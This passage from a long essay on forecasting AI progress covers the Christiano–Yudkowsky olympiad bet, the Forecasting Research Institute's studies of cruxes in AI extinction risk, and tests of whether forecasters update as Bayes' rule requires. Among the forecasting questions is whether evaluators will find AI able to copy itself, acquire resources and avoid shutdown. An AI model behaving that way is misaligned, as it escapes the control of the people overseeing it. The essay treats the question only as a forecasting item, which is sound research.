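Christiano did not expect the first, and thought the third would come only after humanity had already faced the risk from misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on economic growth, offering a 25% chance of four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano suggested betting on softer versions of the claims, such as training runs costing $1 billion. He argued that worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified.

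The difference between their views made bets hard to find. Christiano expected current trends to continue, so he could name many developments he thought improbable. Yudkowsky thought trends might continue or break, so he spread his probabilities widely, and he said it was hard to find anything he was 75% sure of that Christiano put at 25%. Their most quotable disagreements were about the economy just before superintelligence, when there would be little time to settle a bet.

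Only Christiano made a bold prediction in the bet, because Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and so also expected no gold. A reader thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and Christiano said this made him uneasy. He would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the unusual view.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems, which was silver-medal level. The systems took up to three days, far longer than contestants are allowed. Under Christiano's terms nobody gained credit.

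The silver result mattered for Christiano's stated update because it made a later gold more likely. The market price for gold by the end of 2025 was soon 69%. A forecaster who accepted that figure but stayed at 25% on transformative AI by 2040 could rise to at most 0.25/0.69, or 36%, after a gold, which is less than the 40% he had stated. His promise not to update on silver was coherent only if silver was the final result. Another olympiad was still to come, so part of the update to 40% was already due in 2024.

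The prediction about the hardest problem nearly failed at the same olympiad. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and AlphaProof did not solve it. The rule worked as Christiano intended. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that no human would want to write.

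Before the 2025 olympiad there was some doubt about the bet's deadline. Yudkowsky originally spoke of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's post required an AI built before the olympiad. This worried traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market that a reader had opened for the bet, because the market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success. Yudkowsky told them that he and Christiano would work out how to settle the bet and "hopefully write that up".

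Christiano posted criteria there that *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold, within four and a half hours a day. The company that built the AI could grade the AI's proofs itself if its conclusion was defensible, but it could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He said he would have given a 10% chance instead of 8% if the system could have attempted the 2025 problems at any time until December.

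OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was just enough for gold. The year before, Willison recalls, people had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language for DeepMind's systems. The 2025 systems were language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

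The olympiad certified Google's result but not OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI had not officially entered, and relied on three former medallists to grade its proofs. The outcome of the bet was the same whichever result one trusted, and since both came in July, the ambiguity about the deadline didn't matter either. Yudkowsky won his bit, and a reader noted under Christiano's post that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

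Christiano's other prediction held. Problem 6 in 2025 was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and no AI solved it at the olympiad. He gained no credit over Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for an AI solving the hardest problem. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, twice Christiano's 4%, Christiano would have gained only about 0.06 bits.

### How much the gold medal taught

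Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about what AI could do, because of the problems that happened to come up. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five problems that the systems solved between 5 and 25, and the one they failed 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

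AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved problem 6 from 2024, which was rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The new systems therefore had little chance to show a new ability at the 2025 contest. Their failure on the one very hard problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

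Epoch AI does credit the systems with greater reliability. The systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program can check.

Before the contest, Epoch AI had warned that medals are a "fickle metric" because the gold threshold depends on how human contestants do. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but almost all of that probability came from scenarios that would reveal little. It gave only a 5% chance that a general language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. That unlikely event technically happened, since the language models solved problem 3, but the problem was unusually easy that year. The forecast therefore had the same weakness as the bet, because it relied on a threshold that is normally harder to cross.

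Others thought the result meant more. A comment under *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that OpenAI's system may have shown a new capability by reliably writing correct proofs, possibly without much specialisation for contests. Publicly available models could not do this, even for difficult problems whose answers they found. *GDM also claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong post, describes DeepMind's result as even more surprising because its proofs were so well written. Some insiders had not expected gold so soon either. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI recalls that in his first week at the company he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

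These readings differ partly because they start from different dates. Epoch AI compared the medal with what AI systems could do in the spring of 2025, while Christiano's stated update was relative to what he knew in early 2022. Someone could have learned a great deal about AI and mathematics over those three and a half years, but little of it in July 2025. Some uncertainty seems to have remained until late, since the probability of gold on Manifold was still only 45% at one point after Christiano posted his criteria.

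Epoch AI's reading matters more for the update on hard takeoff. Christiano would have taken gold as a sign that progress does not come smoothly from scaling. If the medal was instead another small step after the 2024 silver and the problems solved that spring, it is weaker evidence of abrupt progress than he assumed. He had also said in advance that he would update less if AI won gold in only one of the four years and did not solve the hardest problem, as happened.

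Christiano explained his 8% before the result was known, in the comment that set out his criteria. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the claim they disagreed on most. He also thought he had kept the final figure low partly to stay consistent with his first guesses. But he did not blame the figure mainly on these mistakes, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had wrongly expected that the most likely route to gold was a more traditional theorem prover in an easy year. He had also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, and this held at the 2025 olympiad.

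Neither man appears to have published the probabilities he held after the result. Yudkowsky also does not seem to have stated numerical updates beforehand, so his later beliefs could not be compared with them. Christiano's 40% and 50% cannot be taken as his beliefs after July 2025, because he had seen more than three years of other evidence about AI by then. One reader who returned to the post after the market resolved had "lost track" of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

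## Choosing questions by how much their answers would change beliefs

Christiano and Yudkowsky came across the olympiad question during an argument and never found a second one. A more systematic method is to collect many candidate questions, ask people in advance how each answer would change their beliefs, and calculate which answers would change them most. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Tetlock, did this in two studies of whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. FRI was looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view on a larger question, and mostly wanted ones that would resolve by 2030.

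### Value of information

FRI scores questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to change one person's beliefs. It uses this measure because a question is a poor choice if its dramatic answer is very unlikely or its likely answer is barely relevant.

This needs a measure for the size of a change. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a belief that moves from p to q, it is

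D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the number of bits by which someone who believes q expects to beat someone who reports p on the log score. The value of information averages this quantity over the two possible answers. With H as the larger claim and E as the crux, it is

P(E) × D(P(H|E), P(H)) + P(not E) × D(P(H|not E), P(H))

A question can be worth at most as much as learning whether H itself is true. The value of learning that is the entropy of the current belief p, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0.81 bits for a belief of 25% but only 0.08 bits for a belief of 1%, because someone at 1% is already fairly sure of the answer. FRI therefore also reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum, so that it can compare people whose beliefs are far apart.

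Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues illustrate the scale in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with two imaginary participants, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical of it.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Belief if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Belief if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
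| Divergence if it happens | 0.178 bits | 0.0253 bits |
| Divergence if it does not | 0.008 bits | 0.0033 bits |
| Value of information | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
| Maximum | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned participant's question provides over five times as many bits, but the sceptic's question removes a larger share of a much smaller uncertainty. A question that could cut a belief from 25% to 6% scores only about 5% because it has a four-in-five chance of coming out the other way, which would move the belief by less than five points.

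By the same formula, the olympiad question was worth about 0.007 bits to Christiano, or 0.8% of the maximum, based on his stated update on transformative AI by 2040. For his belief about a hard takeoff, the share is about 1.3%. The question was easy to define and settle, but he could expect to learn very little from it.

### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. FRI's second measure, the value of discrimination, is two people's current disagreement minus their expected disagreement after they learn a question's answer. It is negative if the answer is expected to increase their disagreement. For beliefs a and b, the disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), the sum of what each person would gain on the log score by switching to the other's belief, if the other is right.

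The calculation needs a single probability for the crux, but the two people may give different ones. FRI combines them by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an almost perfect example. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI enormously accelerates economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. Alice gives that acceleration a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether or not it happens, they will nearly agree afterwards, and the question achieves 99.3% of the maximum.

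The example works because Alice and Bob disagree about the crux. If they gave it the same probability, its answer could not be expected to bring them closer. Each person's present belief is the average of their two possible later beliefs, weighted by the probability they give each answer. If both use the same weights, the present gap between them is the weighted average of the two later gaps, so one answer may narrow the gap only if the other widens it. The same is true of the log measure. A useful shared crux, like a useful bet, therefore has to be a question to which the two people give different probabilities.

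### Getting better questions from interviews

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions than forecasting sites already had. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then asked for an event, usually by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change this estimate. The interviewee then assumed that this event had happened and named a later one that would change the estimate further, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible outcome with its own probability and updated belief.

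Most of the interviewees' ideas were too vague to resolve, so FRI's staff turned them into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the danger, spent about a minute rating each one, and FRI used these and other ratings to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. McCaslin and colleagues could then compare 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

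Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 40 studies. For questions that resolve later, the difference was elevenfold but not statistically significant (p = .10).

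The popular questions were easy to beat, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. People forecast on them because they find the subject interesting, and nobody chose them as evidence about extinction. The questions about films made by AI and chess played by language models both scored 0.00%. The result shows that aiming for informative questions helps, but a comparison with questions chosen quickly for the same purpose would better show whether the interviews were worth the effort.

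Even the best 2030 question averaged only 3.55% of the maximum score. It asks whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of some part of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year or keeping 5% of its voters from a national election. Most of the average came from one rater, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers score 25% of the maximum. The other seven raters averaged about 0.5%.

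When probabilities are tiny, the measure is also very sensitive to small changes in a rater's answers. If that rater had said 5% instead of 10%, the score would have fallen from 25% to about 10%. Few people can say whether an event they consider almost impossible should raise their probability of extinction fiftyfold or a hundredfold, and they couldn't work it out from any record of past forecasts.

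The comparison with popular questions also doesn't cover people who are worried about AI, because only the sceptical superforecasters rated the full set. Eleven concerned experts rated smaller selections that included two of the popular questions. They gave one of these, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, the third-highest score of the 13 questions they saw, though the sceptics had ranked it near the bottom. The experts also gave a high score to a question that FRI had picked at random from the low-rated ones to check its filtering. With four to six experts per question, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

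### Two months of argument about AI risk

The other study was an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

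The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On the calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

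The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three might have lowered their estimates even without the project.

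Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for more careful forecasts, of about an hour each, on four questions. Participants gave the probability of each crux and the probability of a catastrophe if the crux happened. FRI used the coherence rule to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the crux did not happen.

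The table gives Rosenberg and colleagues' results for six of the questions. The first two columns of figures show each group's median value of information, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows the share of disagreement that the answer should remove for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
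| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
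| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something important. But such a question does little to identify what they would have learned, and the two sides trust different people. For example, the median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

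Questions about several events that people often discuss as signs of AI's progress or danger had no informational value for the median member of either group. These events included 4% economic growth, AI writing successful apps and academic reviews, and the US government requiring tests before companies release AI systems. Many participants did not see 4% growth as historically surprising or clearly connected with AI risk.

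Value of information also gives low scores to some events that would alarm people. If AI systems caused two separate disasters by 2030, the second with more deaths than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so the question scored 0.01%. FRI calls such events "red flags". A government deciding what to watch for might care more about red flags than about high-scoring questions, because it needs to know which events would justify emergency action, even if they are unlikely.

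### What the best shared crux would do

The most promising shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which evaluates advanced AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". FRI asked a quick and a careful version of this question, and one or the other was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

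Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Belief in a catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Belief if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Belief if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The disagreement narrows only if the evaluators do not find the dangerous abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. If they do find them, Yael becomes much more worried, Blake hardly changes, and the gap grows by more than seven points.

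The geometric mean of the pair's odds gives the crux a probability of 22.2%. At that probability, the log measure of disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap shrinks from 22.7 to 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the gap in points. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives 21.7, a reduction of one point instead of 1.2. Either way, the best shared question that 22 people found in two months would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement unresolved.

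Yael does not expect the gap to narrow by even that one point. Using her own probability for the crux, the average later gap is still 22.7 points, because she cannot expect her own belief to fall. Using Blake's probability, it is 20.9 points. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's opinion that Yael is too confident about what the evaluators will find.

The same reasoning explains why the question about alignment researchers would widen disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at almost zero, gave the halving a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way. The compromise probability of the halving is under 5%, so Riley will probably end up more worried and further from Claire.

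Participants disagreed about the direction in which the evidence from METR would shift their beliefs. Some concerned participants said they would be reassured if evaluators found dangerous abilities by 2030, because it would show that the tests worked in time. Others thought it would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner. One sceptic noted that a system might meet the criteria "only barely". When people imagine different events that would each count as a "yes", their apparent disagreement about evidence is partly about what the question will turn out to mean.

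### How much the measurements can bear

FRI asked the METR question twice with slightly different wording, which provides a rough, unplanned check on how stable people's answers were. The sceptics' median value of information was 0.05% of the maximum in the quick version and 0.90% in the careful version. The concerned group's median probability for the crux fell from 40% to 25%. The careful version is presumably better, but most of the ranking is based on quick forecasts.

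This also affects the most encouraging figure in the study. Rosenberg and colleagues took the question with the highest value of information for each participant. The median of these highest values was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics, as the two imaginary participants illustrate. But anyone who makes more than 30 hurried estimates will overstate some of them, and the highest tends to be an overstatement, so the true figures are probably lower.

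Beliefs about the larger question were not very stable either. When FRI surveyed the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study again in early 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This raised the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues cannot say whether the change came from news in the intervening months or from thinking through the scenarios. If it came from thinking through the scenarios, the earlier stated updates started from beliefs that more thought would have changed.

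Ten cruxes with small effects would probably remove less than ten times as much disagreement as one, because their answers can overlap. For example, if AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, it is also more likely to write and deploy other AI, so the second answer adds less information once the first is known. The adversarial collaboration did not ask for forecasts on combinations of cruxes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists this as an open question.

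McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions, which have 16 possible sets of answers. If all four turned out badly, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its earlier value. A set of related questions can therefore change people's beliefs much more than one question can. But each extra question doubles the number of cases, so with ten questions a forecaster would have to consider 1,024.

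The Forecasting Research Institute also argues that people who disagree a lot probably cannot find a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed, "they would already disagree less". This is not true mathematically, since Alice and Bob have such a question. The claim is more plausible for people who have argued for a long time. If their disagreement depended entirely on one near-term event, they would probably have noticed, looked at the evidence for it and moved closer already.

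The sceptics' low starting point sets a more definite limit. By Carlsmith's rule, the median sceptic, at 0.1%, can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Nearly all the expected convergence must therefore come from concerned people becoming less worried, and few events before 2030 would reassure them much about the following 70 years. If METR finds nothing, the median concerned participant drops only from 25% to about 23%.

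Answers to questions about later dates would change the concerned participants' beliefs more than answers to questions that can be checked soon. In the conditional-trees study, the experts' average score was 0.63% for questions that resolve in 2030 and 5.9% for those that resolve between 2040 and 2070, one of the few statistically significant differences (p = .043). In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's highest-scoring question, at 8.93%, was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070.

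Even the 2030 questions may take the whole period to resolve, because a "yes" can come early but a "no" can't be confirmed until the end of 2030. Only a "no" narrows the gap between Blake and Yael. FRI has suggested asking participants for their beliefs again after the questions resolve.

In FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk, from which it later recruited the sceptics, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. But forecasters can be this wrong about AI's mathematical ability without having committed themselves to changing their minds about its dangers. When the adversarial collaboration asked about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, the answer was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median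 sceptic.

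## Whether forecasters update as they said they would

In its scores, FRI assumes that people will change their beliefs as much as they say they will. It can check this only as its questions resolve. Tetlock had already tested a similar assumption on political experts and found that most changed their minds less than their own earlier statements required.

### Tetlock's reputational bets

Tetlock reported the test in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock and colleagues recall that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over the whole project, which ran for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, adds that the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. They usually rated the chances of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

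For what Tetlock called reputational bets, experts also said in advance how likely an outcome was if their understanding of the situation was right, and how likely it was if their understanding was wrong. These likelihoods and the experts' initial confidence in their understanding determine how much that confidence should change after each outcome. After the event, Tetlock asked again how confident they were.

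Suppose an expert is 60% confident in their view of a country's politics. They think the government is 80% likely to fall within five years if their view is right, and 30% likely if it is wrong. If the government falls, the likelihood ratio is 8/3, and the odds on their view rise from 3:2 to 4:1, or 80%. If it survives, the ratio is 2/7, and the odds drop to 3:7, or 30%.

Tetlock placed his experts on a scale between two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to criticise their own. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, when their forecasts were wrong, foxes made 59% of the change in belief that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs made 19%. When their forecasts were right, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs 80%.

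The table below applies those averages to the example and shows the resulting changes in confidence, in percentage points. The expert's own numbers imply a 60% chance that the government falls, and the last row uses that chance for its weights.

| | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government falls | +20 | +12 | +16 |
| The government survives | −30 | −17.7 | −5.7 |
| Average change | 0 | +0.1 | +7.3 |

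The foxes updated too little by about the same amount in both directions, so their beliefs do not drift. They may reasonably have held back part of every update because they did not fully trust the likelihoods they had given. That cannot excuse the hedgehogs, because a hedgehog who updates as in the table can expect in advance to end up seven points more confident. This breaks the rule that a forecaster's expected later belief must equal the present one. Some hedgehogs became more confident even after a wrong forecast.

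Tetlock worked out what the experts should later believe from the likelihoods they gave. The experts themselves had not promised to hold any particular belief. Collins reports that few of them considered, without prompting, how likely an event would be if they were wrong. The expert in the example should give the government's fall a 60% chance, but would say 80% if they forgot that their view might be mistaken. Collins also notes that the experts were filling in a survey with no serious stakes, so they may have given many answers without much thought. Careless likelihoods could explain part of the shortfall, but not why hedgehogs accepted so much more of an update when it favored their own view.

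Many experts later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and they remembered their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. People who misremember a failed forecast as a success see no reason to change their minds, so updates stated in advance need to be written down.

### When an excuse is legitimate

Experts whose forecasts failed often explained why the failure should not count. Tetlock calls these explanations belief-system defences, and LeCompte lists seven of them. Hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did.

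Most of these defences fail because the likelihoods already allow for them. In the example, the expert gave the government a 20% chance of surviving even if their view was right. That 20% covers bad luck, delays and unexpected shocks, and the update from 60% to 30% under Bayes' rule already includes it. If the expert cites bad luck as a reason to stay at 60%, they are counting it twice.

A defence is legitimate if it adds information that the original numbers left out, and if the forecaster would accept it from a rival. By that standard, each of the seven can sometimes be fair:

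| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The forecast was right but the timing was wrong | The forecaster had given later dates a substantial probability, and the event then happens |
| It almost happened | The near miss was more likely on the forecaster's view than on the rival view |
| An outside shock changed everything | The forecast excluded such shocks in advance, and a shock would also have cancelled a success |
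| It was bad luck | The forecaster's other predictions come true about as often as their probabilities imply |
| The test was flawed | The question resolved on a technicality that has little to do with the larger claim |
| The future is unpredictable | The forecaster had given a cautious probability |
| It was the right mistake | The forecaster is defending a cautious decision, not the probability behind it |

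The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing is especially tempting in AI. Suppose an optimist gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 15% in 2031 or 2032, and 5% later or never. A sceptic gives 20%, 5% and 75%. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, the sceptic is two bits ahead on a logarithmic score, and the optimist gains nothing by saying that it will come soon. If it then arrives in 2032, the optimist finishes about 1.6 bits ahead, having given that period three times the sceptic's probability. The optimist can recover the loss only once the event happens, and only because they wrote down probabilities for the later dates in advance.

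Near misses should be treated the same way for both sides. Collins reports that experts often asked for leniency because the event they predicted had nearly happened, but almost nobody extended this to others whose predicted event didn't occur. Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for claimed near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses, but according to LeCompte only implausibly large adjustments made them as accurate as the foxes.

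### Psychologists who kept to their predictions

McDiarmid, Smaldino and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in a 2021 study of how psychologists respond to replications, in which other researchers repeat an experiment to see whether its result holds. McDiarmid's thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), describes the design. The 1,096 participants read summaries of studies that several laboratories were about to repeat. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control or prediction condition, later showed participants the replication results, and measured their beliefs again.

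UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) reports that the psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction and were good at predicting how much they would change. But they updated less than they should have, according to a Bayesian model, if they trusted the replications. This was true whether the new evidence supported the original finding or counted against it. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that participants became more critical of a replication when doing so would have protected their earlier beliefs, or that personal investment in a finding made them update less.

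This differs from Tetlock's result partly because the two studies measured different things. McDiarmid and colleagues compared psychologists' later beliefs with the beliefs they had predicted, and separately with a Bayesian calculation. Tetlock's figures come only from a comparison with a Bayesian calculation. The psychologists' later beliefs agreed with their predictions but not with the Bayesian calculation. Someone can therefore update exactly as they said they would and still update too little.

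Forecasters can guard against this by writing down both the likelihoods and the beliefs they would hold after each outcome. The expert in the earlier example might say they would drop from 60% to 50% if the government survived, when their own likelihoods imply a drop to 30%. They can then decide which number they don't believe before the outcome gives them a reason to prefer one.

The psychologists also had an easier task than most forecasters. A replication produces a number that bears directly on the original claim, while a political event or a new AI system can support a broad worldview in many ways. AI forecasters who have taken a public position on timelines are probably closer to Tetlock's experts in this respect, although nobody has repeated his test on them.

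### A test that needs no stated update

Most forecasters revise their probabilities without first saying how they would respond to news. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that such revisions can still be tested, because people who change their minds a great deal should also, on average, become more certain.

A forecast's movement over a period is the sum of the squared changes in its probability. Its uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. This is also the Brier score that someone who believes p expects from reporting it honestly. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

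The proof takes one step. If a belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian who assigns probability p expects their next probability, q, to equal p on average, so the expected value of p − q is zero. The whole expression therefore has an expected value of zero at every step, and so does its sum over many steps.

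Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both will be heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to zero, a squared change of 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

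Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 20% chance, rises to 30% after an impressive new model, returns to 20% after a disappointing one, and keeps alternating. Each move adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the sum of squared changes. After twenty moves the sum is 0.20, and the forecaster is back at 20%, having learned nothing on balance. A Bayesian who starts at 20% can expect a sum of at most 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, even if they eventually learn the answer for certain.

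This is evidence that the forecaster overreacts to news, but not proof. The 0.16 is an average, and a Bayesian can exceed it when the news happens to point one way and then the other. Because movement is never negative, a Bayesian's chance of reaching 0.20 is at most 0.16/0.20, or 80%, which rules out very little. Augenblick and Rabin derive a stricter limit, under which a Bayesian starting at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2, which would take more than 200 of these ten-point moves.

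Their limit is cautious because it allows for every possible pattern of movement. Carlsmith's rule gives a tighter limit for this particular pattern. A Bayesian at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%. One at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, since the probability that the event does not happen then rises from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such rises, each followed by a fall, is therefore at most (7/12)¹⁰, or about one in 220. But almost any long sequence of beliefs is improbable if someone describes it exactly after seeing it, so this figure would count fully as evidence that the forecaster is not Bayesian only if an observer had predicted the alternation beforehand.

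Even if forecasts clearly moved too much, we would not know why from that alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that people can also update too much because they neglect earlier evidence each time new evidence arrives. Large random errors in the reported numbers have a similar effect.

### Too much movement and too little

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made on nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so the tendency seems to be a stable trait. By contrast, prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that were probably noise from individual trades.

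The forecasters updated too much, which is surprising because Tetlock's experts had updated too little. Tetlock and colleagues also say that underreacting to news was a bigger problem than overreacting in forecasting tournaments from the same period.

Forecasters can both overreact and underreact if the error depends on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster who follows the daily news sees many weak signals, and small overreactions to them add up to excess movement. The failure of a bold prediction is a strong signal, and a hedgehog who gives it only a fifth of its proper weight will still show little movement.

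If AI forecasters behave the same way, they will move their timelines too much after each new model or benchmark score and too little when a milestone they staked their view on is reached or missed. The movement test can detect the overreaction from a long series of revisions, but an update stated in advance is better for detecting the underreaction because it specifies the right response to one important result.

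### Revisions of AI timelines

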